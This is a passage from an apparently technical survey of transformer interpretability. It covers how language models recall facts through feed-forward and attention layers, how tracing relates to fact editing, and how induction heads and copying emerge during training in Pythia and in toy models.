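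1. The model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save all the internal vectors.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved vectors at one token position for a few neighboring layers.

The tracing effect is the probability that comes back in the third run:

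$$p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noisy subject, restored vectors})-p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noisy subject}).$$

A large effect means the restored vectors carry information the model needs for the answer. The technique showed that early and middle feed-forward layers are important at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle", which the model splits in two).

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how this information reaches the end of the prompt. They tested GPT-J and a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each. They describe three steps, which the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" and its answer, "Apple", can illustrate.

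As "Beats Music" passes through the layers, the model first adds information about the company to the vector at the name's last token. To measure this, Geva and colleagues applied the model's unembedding to that vector at each layer and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the later layers, nearly half of these were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, they included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Canceling the output of early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while canceling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

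Attention then passes the relation to the last position. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to other positions, over a window of several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers for this were earlier than those for blocking attention to the subject.

Finally, attention extracts the answer. In the middle and upper layers, blocking attention to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. When Geva and colleagues read out what GPT-2's attention layers added at the last position, the model's eventual answer was the top token in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward layers. In the cases where attention's top token was the answer, that answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own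 vector, so attention was also selecting among the subject's attributes.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this field, that finding information in a network doesn't show that the model uses it. For example, the vector for Joe Montana may contain "quarterback" without the model using it. Geva and colleagues have better evidence of use. When they fed the attention layers an earlier, less enriched version of the subject's vector, extraction fell by up to half.

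Some of the support for an answer comes from the relation rather than the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which attend to the words for the relation and raise the scores of many answers that fit it. For the Madrid prompt, such a head might raise the scores of countries in general. These heads depend very little on the subject, though preliminary results suggest this is less true in larger models. They would help explain why wrong answers of the right type often appear among a model's top predictions.

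The three steps describe successful recall, because Geva and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model's top prediction was the correct answer. GPT-J gets only about 13% of CounterFact right by that standard. The Madrid prompt would not have qualified in the untruncated Pythia model, whose top prediction is "the". The enrichment of "Madrid" may work normally in that model, with support for "the" outweighing it at the end, or it may be weaker to begin with.

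### Generic words and facts in feed-forward layers

LASER's suggestion that feed-forward layers promote "the" at the expense of facts seems to conflict with Geva and colleagues' finding that these layers supply most of the information about the subject. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues mention that feed-forward layers may store general statistics, such as "to the", or factual knowledge.

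Differences in layer and position explain most of the conflict. The enrichment happens in early layers, at the position of "Madrid". The truncation that brings out "Spain" is in the last layer, and no later attention can move information between positions. Changes to that layer's output at "Madrid" therefore can't affect the next word, so the truncation must act only at the position of "in". The same holds for GPT-J on CounterFact, where the best setting was also in the last layer. Sharma and colleagues' finding that truncating early feed-forward layers damages answers is also consistent with this explanation, since those layers add the facts.

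A feed-forward layer applies the same weights at every position but receives different vectors, so a single layer could in principle add facts at "Madrid" and favor "the" at "in". The claims that feed-forward layers store generic words and that they store facts can therefore both be true, though each is incomplete.

The division by depth isn't strict either. The bigram subnetworks described earlier lie mostly in the first feed-forward layer, far from the layers where LASER works best, so a model may store the link from "in" to "the" in more than one place. Late feed-forward layers also sometimes promote the right answer, as the 31.3% in Geva and colleagues' results shows.

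Attention layers store some facts too. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked a subject token to the answer. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network, and some heads held hundreds of them. The percentages are approximate because the method tests weights on raw token embeddings instead of the enriched vectors that the heads receive. If they are roughly right, most extractions had no such link, and attention probably worked mainly by selecting from what feed-forward layers had already added.

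The usual view that feed-forward layers store common associations and attention handles context therefore fits copying better than factual recall. A model could copy "Mary" from the prompt mostly without feed-forward layers, and in a small model trained only to copy, removing a feed-forward layer improves the answers. But removing the early feed-forward layers from a model that recalls facts would very likely leave it unable to answer "Spain".

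### Locating a fact and editing it

If early and middle feed-forward layers store facts, changing those layers should be the best way to change a fact. Meng and colleagues based an editing method called ROME on this reasoning. ROME makes a small change to the output matrix of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer. They chose layer 6 as the default for GPT-J based on average tracing results.

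Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work for an individual fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, such as the country of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and edited each one in several layers to give a false answer (Sweden, in this case). They measured success as a fraction of the largest possible improvement:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{Sweden})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{Sweden})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{Sweden})}.$$

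Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit at that layer, although they should be if edits work best where a fact is stored. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The standard methods edit layers 4 to 9, and their edits worked even though tracing placed many of the facts outside those layers.

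ROME's high success rate may partly explain this result. Its average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Failure in the last layer is unsurprising, because ROME changes the model's internal state at the subject's position and no later attention can carry that change to other positions. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. A ceiling effect therefore doesn't fully explain the lack of a relationship, at least for models of this size.

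Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas an editor needs to know where a change would alter the answer. They therefore don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Because each layer adds to a running total, a strong enough addition in one layer can override the contributions of several others. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, but they find this puzzling because later layers usually need the right input from earlier ones. Tracing was more useful for choosing the token position than the layer, since ROME works better on average when it targets the last token of the subject.

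This objection also applies to claims about generic words. Truncating the last feed-forward layer makes "the" much less likely after "Madrid is located in", but that doesn't establish that the layer stores the link between "in" and "the". The truncation might remove the last step of a computation that starts much earlier. Sharma and colleagues make no claim about where facts are located.

### Truncation at earlier checkpoints

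Most of these experiments altered finished models, so they can't show how the different roles developed. Chen and colleagues also applied truncation at checkpoints throughout Pythia's training. On the Mary-and-John sentences, truncation began to help after about step 2,000, around when the correct name became the unaltered model's most likely next word.

If the model had learned to choose the correct name much earlier and "the" had merely hidden it, truncation should have revealed the name earlier too. The timing suggests that the ability was still missing or very weak during the first 1,000 steps. This assumes that truncation also removed support for "the" at those early checkpoints. Chen and colleagues list only one setting for this model and task, and at step 500 the support for "the" may have been in other layers. Searching for the best setting at each checkpoint, and testing it on new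 sentences, would show whether it was.

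## Evidence from attention heads: when models learn to copy from the prompt

Truncation at early checkpoints suggested that Pythia could barely choose the right name during its first 1,000 steps, even with less support for "the". To find out what was missing, we can look for attention heads that copy from the prompt. The best-studied of these are induction heads, which a simple test can detect at any checkpoint, even if the model's top prediction is still "the".

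### How an induction head works

After the prompt A B C A B, C is likely to come next because the sequence is repeating. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers make this prediction with a pair of attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous token and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The vector at position 3 then contains both "C" and "preceded by B". The head in the later layer is the induction head. At position 5, where the current token is B, it compares B with what the previous-token head wrote at every position. The match is at position 3, so the induction head attends there and copies C, which raises C's score.

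| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Preceding token, added by the first head | none | A | B | C | A |
| Position the induction head attends to | no match | no match | no match | 2 | 3 |
| Token whose score rises | none | none | none | B | C |

The circuit normally needs two layers because position 3 must already contain information about B when the induction head compares that position with the current token. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A, B and C are, so it also works for pairs that never occurred in training.

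The standard test takes advantage of this. Researchers show the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. Ordinary word statistics are no help with random tokens, so only copying can predict the second half. The prefix-matching score of a head is the average attention it pays, during the second half, to the token it ought to copy. In the notation used earlier for attention weights,

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{t=51}^{100} a_{t,\,t-49}.$$

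The token at position *t* first appeared at *t* − 50, and the token that followed it there is at *t* − 49. A high score shows only where a head attends. To count as an induction head, the head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, from tiny one-layer models to one with 13 billion weights. They measured how much each model's predictions improved with more preceding text by taking the difference between its loss on the 500th token of a text and its loss on the 50th, which they call the in-context learning score.

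In models with at least two layers, the gain was under 0.15 early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means that the model typically assigns the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The paper places the change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, although it gives 1 to 3 billion for its small models. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

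Olsson and colleagues also checked which predictions changed, using the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the transition, the model was much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It was worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying from the prompt can therefore cause wrong predictions, just as defaulting to a common word like "the" can.

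### Which claims are causal

Induction heads and the gain from context appear together in dozens of models, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But both could result from something else. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the transition might be the point at which a model learns to combine its layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each larger model, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. Only about one of these falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so the timing of both changes in these models is known only roughly.

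To go beyond timing, the team changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. When a head decides how much attention to pay to position *j*, it uses a vector called the key, $k_j$. The modified models replace it with a blend of the keys at positions *j* and *j* − 1:

$$k_j \leftarrow s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this "smeared key", the key at C already contains information about B, so the circuit no longer needs a separate previous-token head and fits into one layer. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that the transition depends on being able to look up a token by what came before it. It is weaker evidence that induction heads do most of the work, since a smeared key would also help any other head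 that uses pairs of tokens.

The team then removed heads one at a time from trained small models (up to six layers). In models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the gain from context came from induction heads. They did not run this test on the larger models. The table gives the team's ratings of the evidence. "Larger" models there have 13 million to 13 billion weights.

| Models | Induction heads contribute to the gain | They account for most of it |
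|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feed-forward layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Larger | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Pythia belongs in the last row, where the evidence is weakest. Some induction heads in larger models do more than copy literally. In the model with 13 billion weights, one head that passes the test on random tokens also attends from a sentence in one language to the corresponding words in another. Such examples are anecdotal, but they show that a head can match tokens by meaning, which a sentence like the one about Mary and John might require.

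### Dating the change in Pythia

At Pythia's 2.1 million tokens per step, the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens falls between steps 1,190 and 2,380, and the window for the small models falls between steps 480 and 1,430. Pythia began to prefer the correct name to both "the" and the giver's name after about step 2,000, inside the first window and later than the second. This comparison only converts tokens to steps, and the models learned from different text with different settings.

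Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured this directly by scoring every attention head in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, including the size that Chen and colleagues used. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 in all seven, though this date is approximate because the study used only eight checkpoints. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads, which induction heads rely on, emerge at roughly similar checkpoints in Pythia models with 14 million weights that start from different random weights.

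Step 1,000 comes somewhat before the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A difference of this kind is to be expected between models trained with different settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 29 GPT-2-type models in which induction heads formed, varying the batch size *B* (the number of sequences per step) and the context size *C* (the number of tokens per sequence). They added six Pythia models and fitted a formula for the step *U* at which the best prefix-matching score in the model starts to rise:

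$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads appear after about 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Doubling the context size makes them appear after about 35% fewer steps but 30% more tokens. Induction heads can therefore appear at different step or token counts in two runs without any real difference in how the models learn. The number of weights, from 50 million to 6.9 billion, made no measurable difference to when they appeared.

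For Pythia's settings (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step), the formula puts the beginning of the rise near step 400. This does not contradict Yin and Steinhardt's date, because with eight checkpoints one would notice the heads only once they were fairly strong. It isn't an independent check, though, because the formula was determined partly using Pythia models.

| Event | Pythia step | Tokens (billions) |
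|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score starts to rise (formula) | about 400 | 0.8 |
| Correct name starts to rise | after about 500 | 1.0 |
| Induction heads present (measured) | about 1,000 | 2.1 |
| Correct name ahead of "the" and the giver's name | after about 2,000 | 4.2 |

The order makes sense if copying is one of the abilities a model needs to produce the correct name. The names start to rise at about the time copying begins, and the model distinguishes them only later, perhaps because choosing between two names requires more than a basic induction head. Such a head could still help indirectly by matching the second "John" to the first, which later layers could use to identify John as the repeated name. But the table combines an average over 100 sentences with tests on random tokens, and nobody in these studies removed induction heads from Pythia at step 2,000 to see whether the correct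 name lost its lead.

The formula also fits some runs poorly. For the small models of Olsson and colleagues, it predicts a transition at about 0.4 billion tokens, but the transition came at 1 to 3 billion. Those models had a context size of 8,192 tokens, larger than in nearly all the runs used to derive the formula, and their learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens. Either could explain the delay. It would be unwise to use the formula to predict when the transition happens in a current frontier model, especially since Aoyama and colleagues tested no model with more than 7 billion weights.

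Few other public models would help settle the dates. Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia because it was the only public family they found with early enough checkpoints. The original OLMo's first saved checkpoint, for example, comes after about 4 billion tokens, by which time induction heads have probably formed.

### Repeated pairs in the training text

Engineers choose the batch size and context size, but a model also needs training text in which copying helps predict the next token. Aoyama and colleagues describe this property of the text with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A and the second E are followed by the same tokens as the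 first A and E, but the second B and the second F are not, so the reliability is 0.5.

To test the effects of frequency and reliability, the team trained 60 small models on artificial text in which it controlled both, generating the text from the word-pair statistics of web pages. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed as long as the reliability was at least 0.3. When the reliability was 0.1, they never formed, even if 90% of tokens were repeats. This is consistent with models learning to copy only when copying improves their predictions.

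These results suggest that repetition affects whether induction heads form at all. In a separate experiment with real text, the team changed the share of passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the heads stronger by the end of training but had no clear effect on when they started to form. The evidence therefore suggests that timing depends mainly on batch size and context size.

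Another experiment links copying to ordinary word statistics. When models were trained on text in which each token was independent of the one before it, their prefix-matching scores stayed low, even when 90% of tokens were repeats and 90% of those repeats were reliable. Other measures did show some copying in these models. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that when the current token doesn't help predict the next one, a model may not learn to use earlier tokens at all. If so, common word pairs such as "in the" may help copying develop, even though "the" later competes with the copied answer. The experiment doesn't show that a model must learn the word pairs first.

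### Why the change is abrupt

The dates do not explain why copying arrives suddenly. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a model simple enough for exact analysis. The model receives a list of items, each with a random label, followed by one of the items again, and must output that item's label. It has two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and 28*D*² weights, where *D* is the length of the vector for each item (114,688 weights when *D* = 64).

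The team proved that, if all weights start at zero and the data are random in every direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large *D* is. Each of the 19 "pseudo-parameters" controls the strength of one simple pattern in the weights. After training, three of them dominated:

1. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, which is the job of a previous-token head.
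2. The second makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches.
3. The third makes the model output the label it has found.

Together, the three form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the three grew in almost the same way, but slightly sooner. The researchers also proved that the three always emerge in the same order.

This may explain why the learning is abrupt. Finding the right label doesn't help unless the model outputs it, and the model can't find it until each label carries information about its item. So early in training, strengthening any one part lowers the loss only slightly. As one part grows stronger, strengthening the others lowers the loss more. The same reasoning might apply to any ability that needs several parts of a network to work together, including factual recall, but the proof covers only this task.

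The model also differs greatly from a language model. Its task has no common words to predict and no facts to store, so it can't show whether learning "the" delays copying. (Experiments that mix common pairs with copying in toy models address that question.) One of its predictions also seems to contradict the results from real text. In the model, the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, while Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts make induction heads emerge after fewer training steps. Their explanation for a similar conflict with another study probably applies here. A longer context in real text provides more tokens per step and more repeated pairs, whereas in a lookup task with a single answer it mostly adds wrong labels to choose from.

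Depth can also matter in such tasks. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained models to label images of handwritten characters from eight labeled examples, with the labels reassigned in every sequence. An ordinary 12-layer model learned this later than a four-layer model. Two alternatives to the 12-layer design also learned it early: a model that reuses the same four layers three times, and one that starts with four layers and grows to 12 by copying layers during training. The growing model may have learned early simply because it starts as a shallow network. The absence of a size effect in language models therefore doesn't extend to every kind of copying.

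### Examples in the prompt

The in-context learning score covers everything a model gains from a longer text, but "in-context learning" more often means working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt found that different heads matter most for this narrower ability. They call these function-vector heads, after the function vector, a compact internal representation of the task. Adding this vector to a model's internal state can make the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

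To find these heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which removes most of the information about the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. A head scores high if this makes the correct answer more likely. The top 2% of heads on this measure overlapped little with the top 2% of induction heads, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other.

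This correlation had probably misled earlier work. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads in 12 trained models, accuracy on tasks with examples fell. But in models with more than 1 billion weights, disabling only the induction heads that were not also among the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy no more than disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy severely even when they left the top induction heads intact.

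On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads instead mattered more than the other kind in models above 345 million weights, though less clearly as size increased. The two studies therefore agree better than they appear to, because they define in-context learning differently. Their results still conflict somewhat for small models. On the same measure, neither kind of head mattered more than random heads in models below 160 million weights, yet the small models that Olsson and colleagues studied depended heavily on induction heads.

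Function-vector heads appear in Pythia only at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens. Many of them start as strong induction heads and lose that behavior as they change, but the reverse never happens. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may help function-vector heads develop, but they also consider that the same heads may perform several functions at once. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would help decide between these explanations. It would also help explain why accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt starts to improve at around step 1,000, long before function-vector heads are noticeable.

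### What copying can't supply

No token repeats in the prompt "Madrid is located in", so an induction head finds no match and can't supply "Spain". If a text states that Madrid is located in Spain and later repeats "Madrid is located in", an induction head can supply "Spain", but it would supply "Norway" if the text had said Norway. A test of factual recall must therefore keep the answer out of the prompt, or it may measure copying instead.

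Translation takes more than copying from the prompt. The translation head described earlier attends to the right word in the other language, but it doesn't always directly raise the score of the translation, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to complete it. The head finds the relevant place in the prompt, but the link between the two words has to come from the weights. Factual recall also needs both attention and associations stored in the weights, but there, earlier layers add an attribute at the subject's position and attention then extracts it. The test on random tokens doesn't measure this use of stored associations.

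The in-context learning score is also a poor measure of factual knowledge, because it is the difference between the loss at position 50 and the loss at position 500. A model that learns where Madrid is will predict "Spain" better at both positions, so the improvement largely cancels out. The score can therefore stay constant after the transition even if the model keeps learning facts for the rest of training.

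The ablations by Yin and Steinhardt come closer to testing whether induction heads contribute to recall. By their description, the answer to each question was not in the prompt, so the model could not copy it. In models above 1 billion weights, disabling induction heads that were not also function-vector heads made little difference. That counts against pure copying heads playing a large direct role in producing such answers. But the experiments used a mixture of tasks rather than specifically testing facts about particular subjects, and the prompts conveyed each task through ten examples, whereas the Madrid prompt states the relation in words. The heads could also have been important earlier in training but unnecessary by the end.

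Kapl and colleagues found evidence that copying and memorization compete. In another version of their image task, each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, and the examples in the sequence always included the right answer, so the models could either copy the label or memorize it. The team tested copying with new characters and memory with sequences that left the answer out. The models got better at copying early in training, then slowly got worse at it as their memory improved. The grown and reused-layer models kept more of their ability to copy than the ordinary 12-layer model and memorized less.

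So a model can learn to copy before it stores the same answers in its weights, and storing them can partly weaken its copying. It is uncertain how far this applies to Madrid and Spain, because ordinary text often mentions Madrid without naming Spain first. In those cases, a language model can lower its loss only by using what it has stored.

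## Controlled experiments with copying: frequent pairs first, copying second

In ordinary text, a word may be predictable because it appeared earlier, because it often follows the word before it, or because the model has stored a fact. It is hard to tell how much each contributes to a prediction. Artificial text makes this easier because researchers write the rules that generate it. Bietti and colleagues trained small transformers on text in which most characters depend only on the character before, and a few depend on what appeared earlier in the same sequence.

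### Triggers and outputs

The text uses the 65 characters found in a small collection of Shakespeare's writing. A generator produces sequences of 256 characters based on how often each character follows another in that collection. A few characters act as triggers. For each new sequence, the generator draws a random output for every trigger, and that output follows the trigger throughout the sequence. The same trigger will usually have a different output in the next sequence.

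Suppose that "t" is the only trigger and that its output in this sequence is "k". An invented example might begin:

h e r t k i n t k e n d t

The next character must be "k". The table shows what a model would predict at some positions if it repeated whatever followed the current character the last time that character appeared.

| Position | Current character | Prediction from copying | Actual next character |
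|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | t | none | k |
| 8 | t | k | k |
| 9 | k | i | e |
| 10 | e | r | n |
| 11 | n | t | d |
| 13 | t | k | k |

No model can predict the first "k". From then on, copying is always right after "t", but in this example it is always wrong after other characters. For those, the Shakespeare counts are the best guide. If "t" is a trigger in every sequence, a model that uses only pair frequencies can do no better than give "k" a probability of 1/65, a loss of 4.17. A model that copies can bring the loss on each later "k" close to zero.

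With fixed triggers, which are the same characters in every sequence, a two-layer transformer predicted over 99% of outputs correctly, excluding the first occurrence of each trigger. With random triggers, which change from sequence to sequence, it reached 95%. A one-layer transformer reached only about 55%, as expected if copying needs two attention layers. That is still far better than random guessing, probably because an output character appears unusually often in its own sequence, so counting characters already gives a good prediction.

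With fixed triggers, the induction head responded only to the characters that had been triggers in training. The attention layer had in effect stored a list of them. With random triggers, the head responded to every repeated character, so the model also needed a way to distinguish triggers from ordinary repeats. It often predicted the copied character when that character was unlikely to come next according to the Shakespeare counts. This makes sense because a repeated "tk", unlike a repeated "th", is a good sign that "t" is a trigger. Knowledge of common pairs can therefore help a model copy at the right times, even though common next characters and copied ones compete for probability.

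### The order of learning

To see which parts learn first, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model until each trained matrix had one function. One attention head in the first layer finds the previous character. In the second layer, a matching matrix finds the character that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and an output matrix turns it into a prediction. A feed-forward matrix can store the Shakespeare pairs.

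The team treated each matrix as an associative memory, a store of input-output pairs:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^{\top}.$$

Here $u_i$ is an input vector, $v_j$ is an output vector and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between them. If the input vectors are nearly perpendicular, multiplying *W* by $u_i$ returns mostly the outputs linked to $u_i$. Researchers can therefore test a matrix at any point in training by giving it each input and checking whether the right output scores highest.

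When all the matrices trained together, the loss on ordinary characters fell quickly and the feed-forward matrix soon came close to the Shakespeare counts. Copying took longer because the model was slow to learn where to attend. The output matrix also improved early, but this had only a mild effect on the predictions.

In another experiment, the team removed the feed-forward matrix, trained only on the outputs, and froze some of the remaining matrices for the first 300 steps. While the output matrix was frozen, the attention matrices learned nothing. But the output matrix could learn its links while attention was still spread evenly over the sequence, because the sequence always contained the right output. The matching matrix was easier to train before the previous-character matrix than after it. So this copying circuit forms from the output end backward.

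A model with a good output matrix and unfocused attention would raise the scores of every token in the prompt. This might be why Pythia at first gave the two names in the Mary-and-John sentences about the same probability, although its curves aren't enough to confirm it.

The head that finds the previous character learned much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, attribute this to the model having a separate vector for each position, so it has to learn to look one character back separately at each one. When they encoded the distance between characters instead, the model could use patterns throughout the sequence. The slow learning at late positions is therefore partly due to the simplified design.

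Copying also took longer to learn when there were fewer triggers, when the triggers were rare and when they changed between sequences. Fewer or rarer triggers leave the model fewer outputs to learn from. Ordinary characters far outnumber outputs in this text, so the model may learn the pairs first partly because it sees more examples of them, not only because they are easier to learn.

### Adding a generic token

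Chen and colleagues changed the task so that the trigger has two good continuations, as "to" does in the Mary-and-John sentences. There is one trigger, *q*, and each sequence has its own correct output, *y*. A 66th symbol, τ, is the same in every sequence and plays the part of "the". After *q*,

$$P(y)=1-\alpha,\qquad P(\tau)=\alpha,$$

with α = 0.5 in the main experiment. The model trains on predicting the symbol after the last *q* in each sequence. The table gives the best predictions available at different levels of knowledge, and the average loss that results.

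| What the model knows | Probability of τ | Probability of *y* | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.015 | 0.015 | 4.19 |
| How often each symbol follows *q* | 0.5 | 0.008 | 2.78 |
| How to copy as well | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The two continuations are equally common after *q*, so the model gets as many examples of copying as of τ. Copying also lowers the loss more than learning the frequencies does (by 2.09 rather than 1.41). So neither how common a continuation is nor how much it lowers the loss explains why the model learns τ first.

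But the model does learn to predict τ before it learns to copy *y*. Within about five steps it predicts τ with a probability close to 1, and after learning to copy it ends with a probability of about 0.5 for τ. The early figure is ambiguous because the paper describes it both as a probability and as a fraction of predictions, though the order is the same under either reading. If it is the fraction of cases in which τ is the top prediction, a model that knew only the frequencies would score 1, because 0.5 is greater than 0.008. If it is an average probability, the model overestimates τ's true frequency before correcting itself.

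After training, the team removed the second feed-forward layer, and the probability of *y* rose to about 0.98. This result is much cleaner than that of truncation in Pythia because almost all the support for τ came from one removable layer. But removing the layer is an improvement only if τ counts as a wrong answer. On text like the training text, the altered model would have an average loss of at least 1.97, nearly three times that of a model with the correct probabilities.

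The attention head also learned to ignore τ. When τ followed *q* in some places and *y* followed *q* in others, the head attended only to *y*. To see how this developed, Chen and colleagues first trained a model on text without τ, and its head learned to attend to whatever came after *q*. They then added τ to the text and continued training, and the head gradually stopped attending to τ. In the first few steps after this change, the model again predicted τ with a probability close to 1, even though it could already copy. The model can learn to predict the generic token in a handful of steps and temporarily override a working copying circuit, so the lack of such a circuit isn't the only reason the generic token dominates early in training.

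Two features of the task make it a poor guide to the word "the". First, τ is rarer than the other symbols in the sequences, while "the" is the most common word in English. The team's mathematical explanation of why attention avoids τ depends on this rarity, and they note that it would predict the opposite if τ were more common. Second, the model always makes its prediction after *q*, so it never has to learn that τ follows *q* in particular. The feed-forward layer gave τ a high score for every input symbol, so it may have learned only that τ is a common answer. Pythia's early predictions of "the" after prepositions are ambiguous in the same way.

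A separate test used the Shakespeare pairs, which do depend on the current character. The team compared models with the same total number of weights, divided differently between attention and feed-forward layers. After 100 steps, the models with fewer feed-forward weights had a higher loss on the pairs. This is better evidence that feed-forward layers are suited to learning pairs in general.

### Changing the feed-forward layers

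Chen and colleagues trained several versions of the two-layer model to find out where it stores τ. If only feed-forward layers could store a generic continuation, a model without them should be unable to learn τ. In some versions, they replaced a standard feed-forward layer with a linear one, which is a single matrix.

| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | Effect of removing weights after training |
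|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | Removing the second favors *y*; removing the first favors τ |
| Standard | Linear | Removing either favors *y*; removing the first works better |
| Linear | Standard | Removing the second favors *y*; removing the first favors τ |
| None | None | Simplifying an attention matrix favors *y* slightly |

Without feed-forward layers, the attention layers have to store τ as well as copy *y*. Keeping only 5% of the components of one matrix in the first attention layer made the right output a little more likely, but keeping only 1% ruined the model's performance. The matrix evidently held something useful for copying as well as some of the support for τ. For an even simpler model, the team proved that τ is stored in the weakest component of the matrix, where truncation can remove it.

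Where the model stores the generic token τ therefore depends on the architecture. When a standard feed-forward layer comes last, it predicts τ and attention does the copying. When a linear layer comes last, removing the earlier layer works better. With no feed-forward layers at all, attention both predicts τ and copies. The two-layer result doesn't show that a deep model must store "the" in its last feed-forward layer.

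### From 66 symbols to a language model

Toy tasks provide stronger evidence about causes than public checkpoints do. In a toy task, researchers know the correct probability of every symbol, whereas nobody knows what probability "Spain" should have in the Madrid prompt. Researchers can also change one property of the text and train again, or remove a layer and compare the result with a known answer.

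The causes found in these experiments may not be the ones that matter in a large model. Bietti and colleagues name several features their simplified model lacks, including embeddings that adapt to the text and feed-forward layers that can respond to combinations of inputs. They also trained a more realistic version with both, and its learning curves were similar. When they gave each layer four attention heads, one head was mainly responsible for finding the previous character, but several shared the copying, so adding heads made the circuit harder to locate even with two layers.

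Real text also has no symbol that marks where copying is correct. In the trigger task, a model only needs to find the previous "t", but the equivalent step would not be enough to choose between Mary and John.

Neither task involves factual recall. The right output is in the prompt except the first time a trigger occurs, and the model has no subjects with permanent attributes to remember. It does store the Shakespeare pairs or the link to τ, but the cue for these is the latest symbol, not a combination of a subject and a relation. The experiments therefore help explain why a model predicts "the" earlier in training than "Mary", but they can't show whether "Spain" comes late for the same reason.

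### A simpler strategy can delay a better one

In both tasks so far, the model first predicts from its weights and later from the prompt. A model could also go through stages even when all its predictions come from the prompt. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, using sequences made from two or three distinct symbols. Each sequence has its own random table of how often one symbol follows another (a Markov chain), so the model has no fixed pairs to store.

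Consider the prompt A B A A B A B A. A occurs five times and B three times, so a model that counts single symbols would predict A. But A has been followed by B three times and by A once, so a model that counts pairs would predict B. For a chain with *k* symbols and no prior preference among tables, the best estimate is

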